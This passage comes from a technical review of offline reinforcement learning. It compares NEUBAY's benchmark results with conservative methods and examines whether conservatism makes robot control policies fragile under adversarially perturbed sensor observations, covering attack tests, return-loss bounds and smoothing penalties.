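Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It averaged 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, above EDAC and CQL but below the 83.6 of VIPO, the best conservative method in the comparison. On NeoRL, a benchmark with the same three robots but narrower data, it scored 64.7 against VIPO's 73.3. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, it scored 28.8, far below the 64.9 of the best conservative method that uses a world model. NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

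The results across datasets largely fit the slot-machine argument. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and on 5 of 7 with mediocre behaviour but moderate variety. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with mediocre behaviour and little variety.

Some of NEUBAY's results also vary widely between training runs. On Hopper's random data, it averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5 over six seeds. On Walker2d's medium data, its average of 106.4 was the highest in the comparison, but its standard deviation was 23.0, while most of the conservative methods with reported standard deviations were below 3. This variation may matter more than the average to an engineer who can train only one policy and cannot test it before using it.

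Ni and colleagues measured the effect of pessimism by adding a penalty to NEUBAY that lowers each imagined reward in proportion to the disagreement between the world models. At a penalty strength of 1, a transition with average disagreement for the dataset loses one unit of reward. The table gives average scores at different strengths. The rows for AntMaze and Adroit (a robotic hand) leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

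| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Heavy pessimism clearly lowers return, while a light penalty makes almost no difference to the average score on D4RL locomotion. The effect of a penalty varies widely between datasets, however. On Hopper, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random data, with a different penalty strength for each dataset. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version and kept them when they added the penalty. They tuned by running policies in the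 test environment, which would not be possible in a true offline application.

The ablations also show which parts of NEUBAY matter most. When Ni and colleagues ended trajectories at a stricter limit on disagreement, one that about a tenth of the recorded pairs would have exceeded, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the critic's estimates rose far above the actual returns. When they removed the policy's memory, the D4RL average fell only to 75.8, and the NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8. Long trajectories therefore account for much more of NEUBAY's success on the walking robots than adaptation during deployment does. On AntMaze, however, removing the memory lowered the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

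Ni and colleagues use "without explicit conservatism" to mean without deliberately added pessimism, and they don't count general techniques against overestimation from ordinary reinforcement learning as explicit conservatism. NEUBAY still generates no imagined experience beyond the region where its models agree. It also mixes recorded transitions into training, and Ni and colleagues describe a large share of them as a softened regulariser that limits trust in the model. Their results show that value estimates can be kept under control without a penalty on unfamiliar actions, but not that this control is unnecessary.

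### Policies that continue to learn

The case against pessimism is strongest when training continues after the offline dataset. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should then produce a policy that can still improve, even if it performs somewhat worse at first. If conservatism has pushed an action's probability close to zero, the policy will rarely try it in later training, so a good action will usually go undiscovered. They cite evidence from language models that further reinforcement learning often strengthens behaviours a model already has and seldom finds new ones.

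This position paper has no experiments of its own, and three of its four authors also worked on NEUBAY, which supplies much of the evidence. But it does address the obvious objections, including that conservatism should remain the default because overestimation is a technical fact and caution suits high-stakes uses. Ni and colleagues answer that long imagined trajectories can also control overestimation, but they concede that some conservatism may still be necessary and list overestimation among the open problems of their approach. The NEUBAY paper likewise suggests bringing the penalty back where safety comes first.

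Another reply is that offline training only needs to provide a stable starting point, because the policy can explore during later online training. Ni and colleagues accept this when online training is plentiful. But they argue that when it is scarce or expensive, a policy that starts with a narrow range of behaviour may never recover the actions it has lost.

The available benchmarks can hardly settle the question because they rarely test whether a policy improves with further experience. Ni and colleagues propose letting a policy keep its memory across several episodes and reporting the return for each one. This would reveal the strengths of both a cautious policy with a good first episode and an adaptive policy with a better tenth.

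## What robustness to perturbed observations means

The guarantee for pessimism assumes that the policy receives the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, study the case in which an attacker gives the policy a false reading ŝ in place of the true state s. The reward and the next state still depend on s. They call this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In their example, a car hits a wall because it plans its route from a wrong GPS position.

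The attacker may only choose readings close to s. In most experiments, no coordinate may change by more than ε, the perturbation radius. Researchers usually normalise the observations first, so that the same radius suits both angles and velocities. If the knee angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the data, a radius of 0.1 allows an error of up to one degree. The attacker can change all 17 of Walker2d's readings at once, each by up to 0.1 standard deviations.

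For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the false readings, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder, as Zhang and colleagues show with a ring of three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The reward is 1 for moving on from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may report any state as any other, and γ is 0.99.

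- The best policy for true readings moves on from state 1 and then stays in state 2, for a return of 100. An attacker who reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 otherwise, makes every action wrong and reduces the return to 0.
- A policy that tosses a coin earns 50 from every state, with or without the attacker.
- A policy that always stays earns 0 from state 1 and 100 from the other two states, whatever the attacker reports.

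No policy is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay there. But if it ever leaves when it observes "state 1", the attacker can show it that observation in states 2 and 3 and make it leave. There may therefore be no single most robust policy unless someone specifies which starting states matter most.

### Noise, bias and attack

Errors of the same size can have very different effects. Random sensor noise changes at every step, while a constant bias, such as that of a badly mounted gyroscope, stays the same. Neither depends on the policy, but a worst-case attacker chooses the most damaging error for each state, which requires knowing how the policy will respond.

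Suppose a torque is the sum of Walker2d's 17 readings, and ε is 0.05. An attacker who shifts every reading by ε in the same direction changes the torque by 0.85. Uniform random noise changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.12, because most of the errors cancel. The ratio between these two changes grows with the number of readings, from 7 here to about 34 for Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 readings.

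These random torque errors also tend to cancel over time, and their average over 100 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.012. A constant bias of the same initial size keeps pushing the torque in one direction, so a policy that tolerates random noise may still fail with a miscalibrated sensor.

The usual model of imperfect sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, gives each observation a fixed probability in each state. This describes random noise well, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it cannot describe a worst-case attacker, whose choice of errors depends on the policy.

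### The three standard tests

Yang and colleagues evaluated RORL with three tests from earlier work, which differ in how much the tester must know:

- **Random:** the tester draws ŝ uniformly from the permitted readings. This requires no knowledge of the agent.
- **Action difference:** the tester searches for the ŝ that changes the policy's action most, which requires access to the policy.
- **Minimum Q:** the tester searches for the ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the critic's value for the action that the false reading causes. This requires both the policy and the critic.

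The minimum-Q test evaluates the action in the true state s. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of the attack used the false state both to choose the action and to evaluate it. That version could select a false state that represents a bad situation instead of one that causes a bad action.

A weak search for damaging observations can make a fragile policy look robust. Yang and colleagues used two searches. One drew 50 random perturbed observations and kept the most damaging, and the other started from 20 random ones and improved each with ten gradient steps. In the example with 17 readings, the best of 50 random draws changes the torque by about 0.3 on average, roughly a third of the largest possible change. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each reading, and the gradient search did lower performance further in their experiments. However, a gradient search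 that starts from the true observation never moves, because the squared difference between π(s) and π(ŝ) is at its minimum when ŝ = s and its gradient there is zero.

A misleading critic can have the same effect. Suppose the policy's normal action is worth 80, and the attacker can make the policy take either of two others. The first is truly worth 10, but the critic values it at 85. The second is worth 70, but the critic values it at 40. The minimum-Q test selects the second action because the critic gives it the lowest value, so it finds a loss of 10 when a loss of 70 was possible. Offline critics may be especially prone to this problem, because value pessimism lowers the estimates of unfamiliar actions whether or not they are harmful.

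Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the danger with PPO, a popular online algorithm. They trained a Walker2d policy with an average return of 4,620, then perturbed its observations within a radius of 0.05. Over 50 episodes, it averaged 4,480 under random noise, 4,469 under the action-difference attack and 4,589 under an attack that used the critic from training. They then trained a new critic to evaluate the finished policy, with a penalty that kept its estimates from changing sharply between similar actions. Their Robust Sarsa attack, which uses this new critic, reduced the average to 914.

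PPO's critic estimates the value of a state, not of an action, so it was of little use in guiding the attack. On Humanoid, the action-difference attack reduced the return from 5,271 to 1,140, while random noise and the attack based on PPO's critic did not lower the average return. A tester therefore needs to try several strong attacks, and the lowest return among them is the most informative.

The minimum-Q attack is short-sighted even with a perfect critic, because ordinary Q-values are calculated as if all later readings will be correct. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead trains an attacker to minimise the whole discounted return, so the attacker can forgo immediate damage to cause a fall later.

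### From changed actions to lost return

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return an attacker can take away. It depends on the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with the true and the false reading, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probabilities of two actions change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest distance that any permitted perturbation can cause in any state, and R the largest absolute reward. The published bound is

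lost return ≤ 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] R D

The constant needs a small correction. The proof uses a theorem by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which compares the returns of two policies. That theorem divides its first term by 1 − γ, and Zhang and colleagues omit the division. Restoring it gives

lost return ≤ 2 [1 / (1 − γ) + γ / (1 − γ)²] R D = 2 R D / (1 − γ)²

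At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the constant is 20,000 instead of 19,802, so the correction hardly matters in practice. The square arises because the attacker can change an action at every step, and each changed action can affect all later rewards.

The bound is very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The bound improves on this limit only if D is below 0.01. For the change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the bound is 2,000, ten times the largest possible loss. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, D would have to be at most 0.0005 in every state.

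For a deterministic policy, the bound is useless if the perturbation changes the action at all. Torques of 0.300 and 0.301 are different actions, so the distance between the two policies' outputs is 1 and the bound is 20,000. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding normally distributed noise to the action, which makes the two distributions overlap. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation changes the action by a small amount d, the distance is about 0.4 d/σ. (Their theorem gives 0.8 d/σ because its proof mistakenly omits the factor of one half, which makes the bound looser but still valid.) The bound then applies to the noisy policy rather than the original one, and with σ = 0.1 it improves on the obvious limit only if the torque changes by less than 0.0025.

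A different result suits continuous torques better. Achiam and colleagues restate an older identity for the difference between two policies' returns. Applied to a deterministic policy under attack, it gives a discounted counterpart of the term that false readings added to the pessimism bound:

lost return = 1 / (1 − γ) × E[ Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π(ŝ)) ]

where Q is the true Q-value of the undisturbed policy, and the average E is over the states that the robot visits under attack, with later states discounted. If a torque change of d never lowers the Q-value by more than 50d, a change of 0.01 can cost at most 0.5 per step and 50 in total. This is still a cautious estimate, but it takes account of how much the change in action matters.

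Neither bound implies that a large change in action is harmful. Passing an obstacle on the left may be as good as passing it on the right. The action-difference test can therefore find the largest change in behaviour without finding the largest loss.

### Smoothness and the SR²L penalty

A policy is smooth if small changes in the observation cause only small changes in its actions. A critic is smooth if they cause only small changes in its Q-values. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, turn both properties into training penalties for online learning. They call the method SR²L, for smooth regularised reinforcement learning. For a deterministic policy, the penalty is

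E[ max over ŝ within ε of s of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖² ]

where E averages over the states met in training. If the policy outputs probabilities, they replace the squared distance with a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The critic's penalty is

E[ max over ŝ within ε of s of (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))² ]

with the same action a in both terms.

For each state, the program searches for the nearby reading that changes the network's output most. Alongside ordinary training, it adjusts the network to reduce a penalty equal to the square of that change, and a weight sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the output is a torque equal to 20 times a single sensor reading. With a radius of 0.1, a perturbation can change the torque by up to 2, so the penalty is 4. If the torque is only twice the reading, the largest change is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04.

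Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from less data. Physical systems usually change smoothly, so similar states often call for similar actions, and the penalty discourages policies that act very differently in similar states. They present robustness to measurement error as a further benefit. Zhang and colleagues derived a very similar penalty from their bound on lost return.

A smooth critic does not guarantee a smooth policy. Suppose the critic values a torque of −0.8 at 50.1 and a torque of +0.8 at 50.0, and in a neighbouring state the two values are reversed. Each estimate changes by only 0.1, but a policy that picks the torque with the highest value switches from one to the other. If the estimates are correct, the switch reduces the return by only 0.1, so a smooth critic can keep the loss small even when the policy jumps. If they are wrong, the switch may reduce the return by much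 more, and only a penalty on the policy itself would limit the switch.

### When neighbouring states need different actions

Smoothing a policy can reduce its return when the correct action changes abruptly. For example, a robot walking towards a post must steer fully left (−1) if it is left of the centre, or fully right (+1) if it is right of the centre. A policy that switches at the centre avoids the post whenever its readings are correct. If the steering can change by no more than 0.5 when the position changes by 0.1, the switch from −1 to +1 takes up a strip 0.4 wide. Inside that strip the robot steers too weakly, and at the centre it walks straight into the post, even with perfect sensors. However, an attacker who keeps reversing the reported side could make a robot with the abrupt policy swerve back and forth until it hits the post.

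The three-state example quantifies this trade-off. The coin-tossing policy is perfectly smooth and always earns 50, while the best policy for true readings earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one. If an attacker disturbs a fraction p of the episodes from start to finish, the second policy averages 100(1 − p). The smooth policy therefore has the higher average only if p is more than half.

Under some attacks, no policy can succeed. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover even if it loses nearly all its sensor information, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. If a detour gives up little reward, a robust policy should take it. If the bridge is the only route, failure under this attack does not show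 whether the policy could have been better.

Schott and colleagues therefore adapt the strength of the attack to the situation. The attack must leave some policy able to recover a fraction α of the gap between the best return under the strongest permitted attack and the best return without an attack. If these returns are 20 and 100 and α is 0.3, some policy must still be able to achieve 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44. They report that training with intermediate values of α gave better robustness than training with a fixed or randomly chosen radius. In large problems, a learned critic estimates the return still achievable at each attack strength, so errors in the critic can make the attacks too strong or too weak.

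The same idea is useful for testing. A score of 44 under attack is poor if another policy could reach 90, and excellent if no policy could exceed 45. A test with one fixed radius does not distinguish these cases.

### Robust scores and their limits

The clean score is the normalised return with unperturbed observations. The robust score averages the normalised return over a range of perturbation radii. A weighted robust score gives some radii more importance:

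robust score = w₁ · score(ε₁) + w₂ · score(ε₂) + …

The weights add up to 1, and equal weights give the ordinary robust score. Ideally, each weight reflects how often that size of error occurs and how much harm it would cause.

The following invented policies show why the robust score does not measure how much a policy loses.

| Policy | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | Robust score | Loss at 0.15 |
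|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 57 | 6 |

Policy A has the better robust score because it scores much higher than B without perturbations, but its score drops ten times as much as B's at the largest radius. A is the better choice for a robot with mostly small sensor errors. The drop is the better measure of whether a training method makes policies fragile, because the robust score also depends on how well a policy performs on unperturbed observations.

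The ranking also depends on the test's weights and largest radius, even if the policies stay the same. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, B leads by 55.4 to 54. Extending the test to a radius of 0.25 can also put B ahead. If A keeps losing 20 points per step and B keeps losing 2, their equally weighted scores become 50 and 55.

The drop in score under perturbation can also be misleading, because a policy with a clean score of 5 can't drop much further. The safest report therefore gives the whole curve of scores against perturbation radii, along with the attack and the search that produced it.

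### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Attackers can target more than observations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review work from 2021 to 2025 and classify attacks by whether they alter states, actions, rewards or the model. They call for defences that generalise better and need less computation.

Results remain difficult to compare because, as Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) point out in *RoAd-RL*, most studies use their own code, with different attacks, radii and measures. Their software library provides a common set. One of its attacks takes a single gradient step, another takes ten smaller ones, and a third changes only the most influential readings. The library's measures include the area under the curve of return against radius, which is the robust score in another form, and the average return in the worst episodes. This worst-episode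 average can reveal failures that an overall average hides. If 95 episodes score 100 and five score 0, the overall average is 95, but the average of the worst 5% is 0.

Mohan and colleagues tested three online algorithms on a lunar-landing task and a motorway-driving task, with 192 combinations of attack and defence. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks. Averaging the last three observations consistently worked well, but the attacks were given only the policy and not the defence, so they could not adjust for the averaging. An attacker who knew about it could push the readings in the same direction for several steps, which might make the defence less effective.

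Even within this library, the radius limits the change in each reading for policies with a fixed list of actions, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation for policies with continuous actions. In the driving task, which has 25 readings, changing every reading by 0.05 gives a perturbation of length 0.25. A limit of 0.05 on the length is therefore much stricter than a limit of 0.05 on each reading, so scores at the same nominal radius are not comparable between the two kinds of policy.

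## The argument that conservatism makes policies fragile

Yang and colleagues base their case against conservatism on smoothness. They argue that current offline methods let the critic change drastically between neighbouring states, which makes the policy unstable. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Conservative training acts on the states in the dataset.
2. It contains nothing that ties together the values or actions at neighbouring observations.
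3. The critic or the policy therefore changes sharply close to the recorded states.
4. A small perturbation is then enough to change the action.
5. The changed action lowers the return.

Value pessimism and policy constraints affect the action by different routes, so a step can hold for one and fail for the other.

### What conservative losses control

Value pessimism acts on recorded states, where CQL and PBRL both lower the values of unfamiliar actions. Neither method compares a recorded state with an observation 0.05 away. SAC-N takes the minimum over its critics only at states from the data, and the trained policy doesn't use the critics.

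Among the policy-constraint methods, TD3+BC compares the policy's action with the recorded one, again at recorded states. BCQ is a partial exception because it generates candidate actions for every observation, including false ones. But when an observation is false, the candidates suit that observation rather than the robot's true state.

The second step is true of the losses but less so of the networks. A network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so lowering the value at one state usually lowers it at nearby states too. How sharply the output changes between two recorded states depends on the architecture, the length of training and the data. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) suspect that offline methods now differ mainly in their effects on unfamiliar states, "which very few methods explicitly control".

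A bigger problem is that both steps apply equally well to ordinary reinforcement learning. The plain Bellman error also acts only on states in the training data and has no smoothness term. If that were enough to make a policy fragile, SAC and PPO would be fragile for the same reason, without any conservatism. The argument therefore needs a stronger third step, in which conservatism makes the critic or the policy change more sharply than it otherwise would.

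### The CQL demonstration

Yang and colleagues' evidence for sharp changes comes from CQL trained on the Walker2d medium dataset. They drew 2,560 state-action pairs from the dataset and, for each state, used gradient ascent to find the nearby observation that most changed the policy's action distribution. They did this at radii of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.14 on normalised observations, then computed the critic's value for the recorded action at each shifted observation.

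To plot these values, they reduced the 17-dimensional observations to four dimensions with principal component analysis, plotted the values against one of the four, and smoothed the curves with a moving average. The larger the radius, the further the curve moved from the undisturbed one. When they retrained CQL with RORL's smoothing loss, which penalises changes in the critic's values between neighbouring observations, the value function became smoother.

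Finally, Yang and colleagues ran both policies in the simulator at 100 perturbation radii between 0 and 0.15. Even tiny perturbations significantly reduced the return of ordinary CQL. The smoothed version was much more robust, especially at the larger radii. They report these returns only as curves.

The plots of critic values are weak evidence because they include no true values for comparison. If a shifted observation describes a robot that leans further forward, the recorded torque may be worth less there, and a perfect critic would change its estimate too. The moving average also smooths out any sharp changes between neighbours.

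The comparison of returns is better evidence. Smoothing the critic made the policy harder to disrupt, so a lack of smoothness probably caused part of CQL's fragility. But this doesn't show that conservatism caused the lack of smoothness. SR²L, the smoothing method that RORL builds on, improves the robustness of online agents that have no conservative penalty, so smoothing may help most critics.

The experiment covers one task and one algorithm, so it shows only that a conservative policy can be fragile, not that conservative policies usually are or that they are more fragile than others. It also provides no evidence about policy constraints, because CQL doesn't use them.

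The nearest evidence on those methods is a test in which Yang and colleagues smoothed both the critic and the policy of IQL. This made IQL slightly more robust on Walker2d and Hopper and had little effect on HalfCheetah. We would expect a larger gain if a lack of smoothness were the main weakness of such methods. However, the test reused RORL's smoothing settings, and tuning them for IQL might have helped more.

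Park and colleagues describe one way a method of this type could produce a jagged policy. IQL's policy imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so a few transitions can dominate training, and the network may memorise them. On the smallest dataset for a maze task, they found severe overfitting at a high temperature, the setting that controls how fast the weights grow. But a temperature of zero gives plain imitation, and raising it loosens the constraint. Overfitting in this example therefore came with weaker conservatism, whereas the argument requires it to come with stronger conservatism.

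### Action gaps and slopes

Even a critic that changes sharply need not change the policy's action. Suppose the policy picks the highest-valued action from a list. The action gap g is the difference between the highest value and the next highest, and no Q-value changes by more than L per unit of observation. A perturbation of size ε can lower the best action's value by at most Lε and raise a rival's by at most Lε. The best action therefore stays best as long as

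g > 2Lε

and the safe radius is g / (2L).

With a gap of 0.1 and L = 2, the safe radius is 0.025. If a penalty doubles the gap to 0.2 but triples L to 6, the radius shrinks to about 0.017. If it doubles the gap but raises L only to 3, the radius grows to about 0.033. The radius grows only when the penalty increases the gap by a larger factor than it increases L.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a strong enough CQL penalty widens the gap between recorded actions and those the critic would otherwise favour. The wider gap alone should make the policy more robust, but the penalty's effect on the slopes depends on the data. Suppose two recorded observations differ by 0.1 in one reading, and the penalty lowers the value of the unrecorded action by c at each.

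- If the data contain action A at both observations, the penalty widens the gap by c at both and adds nothing to the slopes. The safe radius grows.
- If the data contain A at one and B at the other, and the two actions were otherwise equally good, the gap is c at each. If the critic interpolates in a straight line, each value changes by c over a distance of 0.1, so L = 10c. The safe radius is c / 20c = 0.05, halfway to the neighbour, however strong the penalty.

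In this example, pessimism does harm only if the data switch from one action to another between the two observations and the critic would otherwise have ranked the same action highest at both. If the critic had given A a small but steady advantage at both observations, it would have been safer without the penalty.

The condition g > 2Lε is also stricter than necessary. When a robot starts to fall, the values of all its actions drop together. This makes L large, but it doesn't change which action is best.

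Continuous torques need a different calculation, because there is always another torque right beside the best one and the gap is zero. What matters then is how far the peak of the critic's values moves. Suppose pessimism gives the critic a peak at the recorded torque b(s):

Q(s, a) = 60 − k (a − b(s))²

where k grows with the strength of the penalty. Let b rise from 0.20 to 0.25 when one reading changes by 0.05. The policy's torque then changes by 0.05, whether k is 50 or 500. But the critic's value for the original torque falls by 0.125 if k is 50 and by 1.25 if k is 500. A stronger penalty can thus make the critic look ten times as rough without making the policy any more sensitive. This is another reason not to read too much into the plots of CQL's critic.

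With a policy constraint, a stronger penalty can even make the policy less sensitive to a critic whose slope changes sharply between nearby observations. Under TD3+BC's objective, the best torque is the recorded one plus half the slope of λQ with respect to the torque. Suppose the recorded torques at two neighbouring observations are 0.20 and 0.22, while the slope of λQ is +0.3 at the first and −0.3 at the second. The policy's torques are then 0.35 and 0.07, a difference of 0.28. Halving λ, which gives the constraint more relative weight, changes them to 0.275 and 0.145, a difference of only 0.13. As λ approaches zero, the policy changes only as fast as the recorded actions do, so whether it is safe depends on the behaviour policy.

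### From a changed action to a lost return

For policies that output a single action, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, prove a bound that links the last two steps. If the policy's action changes by at most L_π per unit of observation, then

lost return ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) × [ L_r + γ R_max L_P / (1 − γ) ] × L_π ε

Here R_max is the largest reward, and rewards can't be negative. L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the action, and L_P limits how fast the probabilities of the next states change. If γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, L_r = 0 and L_P = 0.1, then with L_π = 1 and a radius of 0.05, the loss is at most 49.5 out of a possible 100. With L_π = 2, the bound rises to 99, which is almost the largest possible loss.

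A gentle slope therefore protects the return, though Wu, Jin and colleagues point out that a steep one does not necessarily harm it. The theorem also needs some randomness in the environment. In a deterministic simulator, two slightly different torques lead to two different next states, so the distance that L_P is supposed to limit is 1 however close the torques are, and no finite L_P is large enough. The theorem therefore does not cover the standard simulated walkers, and their loss has to be measured in experiments.

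Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (*Towards Robust Policy*, 2024) attacked one method based on value pessimism, CQL, and two based on policy constraints, TD3+BC and BCQ. They trained each on the expert, medium-expert and medium-replay datasets for Walker2d with five seeds. The attacks had a radius of 0.05, and the random noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05.

They ran the minimum-Q attack in two versions, one using the agent's own critic and the other using a new critic trained on up to 10,000 transitions from running the finished policy in the test environment. Each score below is the mean of the middle half of the runs, with the loss relative to the clean score in brackets.

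| Method | Clean | Random noise | Action difference | Minimum Q, own critic | Minimum Q, fresh critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 (−1%) | 70.1 (−5%) | 43.7 (−41%) | 48.2 (−34%) |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 (−2%) | 42.9 (−23%) | 36.7 (−34%) | 13.8 (−75%) |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 (−2%) | 41.8 (−16%) | 17.2 (−66%) | 16.1 (−68%) |

All three methods are fragile under some attack, although ordinary noise hardly affects them. Changes in action are also only loosely connected to lost return. The attack designed to change the action most reduced TD3+BC's return by only 5%, while the attack designed to produce low value reduced it by 41%.

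CQL's loss under attack rose from 34% to 75% when the attacker used a fresh critic instead of CQL's own, while the losses of TD3+BC and BCQ changed much less. This fits the suspicion that value pessimism misleads critic-based attacks. An evaluation that relies on CQL's own critic could therefore make CQL look more robust than it is.

The type of conservatism does not predict the loss in these results. In the worst case, CQL lost 75%, BCQ 68% and TD3+BC 41%. BCQ and TD3+BC are both policy-constraint methods, but BCQ's loss was closer to CQL's. Since all three methods are conservative, the comparison can't show whether conservatism causes the loss.

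### Online agents are fragile too

On the same robot and at the same radius, Zhang and colleagues' online PPO agent lost 80% of its return to an attack with a fresh critic, slightly more than CQL lost. The comparison is rough and the ranking means little, because the two attacks differed in detail and one study reports raw returns while the other reports normalised scores. But an agent without a conservative penalty can evidently be just as fragile. Research on this problem in online learning continues, for instance in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025).

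Offline training could still make policies more fragile for reasons other than conservatism, since the agent never experiences the consequences of its mistakes. *RobustVLA* (2025) supports this view. It studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, with images that are shifted, rotated, recoloured or partly hidden. The paper attributes the trained model's robustness to online interaction and to a penalty on how fast the model's outputs change with its inputs. However, the interaction included these perturbations, so the model could practise on them. An agent that interacted only with clean images might have gained much less.

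The case against conservatism is more direct when the actions are perturbed. Ayabe and colleagues found offline agents more vulnerable than online ones to actuator faults, and *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) calls conservative offline learning and robustness to perturbed actions "incompatible". A faulty motor turns a familiar action into an unfamiliar one, and conservative training has kept the policy from learning to compensate. This reasoning doesn't carry over to perturbed observations, because a false reading doesn't alter the action after the policy has chosen it.

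### Narrow data

A policy trained on a narrow dataset has seen few of the observations that a perturbation can produce. If narrow data were the main cause of fragility, policies trained on expert data should lose the most performance. Nguyen and colleagues report separate results on each dataset for TD3+BC, trained with the settings from its original paper. In the table, the worst attack is the one of their attacks with the lowest average score.

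| Robot and data | Clean | Random noise | Worst attack | Loss under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 43.2 | 42.6 | 22.2 | 49% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 91.9 | 60.1 | 23.8 | 74% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 102.7 | 62.4 | 26.2 | 75% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 32.0 | 32.0 | 13.9 | 57% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.8 | 110.3 | 24.9 | 78% |
| Hopper, expert | 112.3 | 111.8 | 79.3 | 29% |
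| Walker2d, medium-replay | 22.4 | 21.6 | 15.6 | 30% |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 79.1 | 79.8 | 43.9 | 45% |
| Walker2d, expert | 104.7 | 105.4 | 67.3 | 36% |

The HalfCheetah results fit the prediction well. Random noise lowered the score of the policy trained on expert data by 39%, but that of the policy trained on the more varied medium-replay data by only 1%. Under the action-difference attack, the expert-data policy scored lower than the medium-replay policy, 32.5 against 37.6, so its higher starting score doesn't fully explain its larger loss.

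The Hopper results contradict the prediction, because the expert-data policy was by far the most robust of the three. On Walker2d, the expert-data policy's loss was between those of the other two. Narrow data may therefore matter on some robots, but they don't explain the whole pattern. The datasets also differ in how well the behaviour policy performed. HalfCheetah's expert policy runs much faster than the medium-replay one, and a fast gait may be harder to keep stable regardless of the training data.

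The table is also evidence against a simple version of the conservatism argument, because the loss ranged from 29% to 78% even though the method and its cloning term stayed the same. Conservatism could still contribute to the loss, but its effect must depend heavily on the robot and the data.

### Poor generalisation to new states

Park and colleagues offer a broader explanation of why offline policies underperform. They trained IQL policies offline on six D4RL tasks, then continued training them with online interaction. During the online phase, they measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's on the training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states the policy itself visited. In many environments, only the error on the visited states shrank. That error was also the best predictor of performance.

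They conclude that offline methods may already do nearly as well as possible on familiar states, and that performance depends mainly on how well the policy generalises to unfamiliar ones. More varied data helped in a maze task and a pen-turning task, even when the variety came from noise that made the recorded actions worse.

Park and colleagues also adjusted each action during deployment in the direction that raised the critic's value, which improved performance on many tasks, often considerably. The critic must therefore have contained useful information about states where the policy chose poor actions. The CQL demonstration focuses on the critic, but in these tasks the policy caused at least part of the poor performance.

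Poor generalisation, the explanation given by Park and colleagues, could explain some of the fragility without any reference to conservatism, since a perturbed observation may resemble nothing in the data. But they did not perturb the observations, and their explanation can only be partial. A policy that generalises well chooses an action that suits the state it observes, even if that state is unfamiliar. When the observation is false, the right action is the one that suits the true state, which the policy can't see. Better generalisation therefore removes only those errors in which the action would have been wrong even if the observation had been true.

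### Varying only the strength of conservatism

The most direct test would be to train one method on one dataset at several strengths of conservatism and compare how much return each policy loses when its observations are attacked. No published study seems to have done this, though the literature is large and one may exist. Researchers do vary the strength for other purposes. Kumar and colleagues, measuring performance on unperturbed observations, compared a fixed α of 5 in CQL with an automatically tuned one and found similar returns except on the AntMaze tasks.

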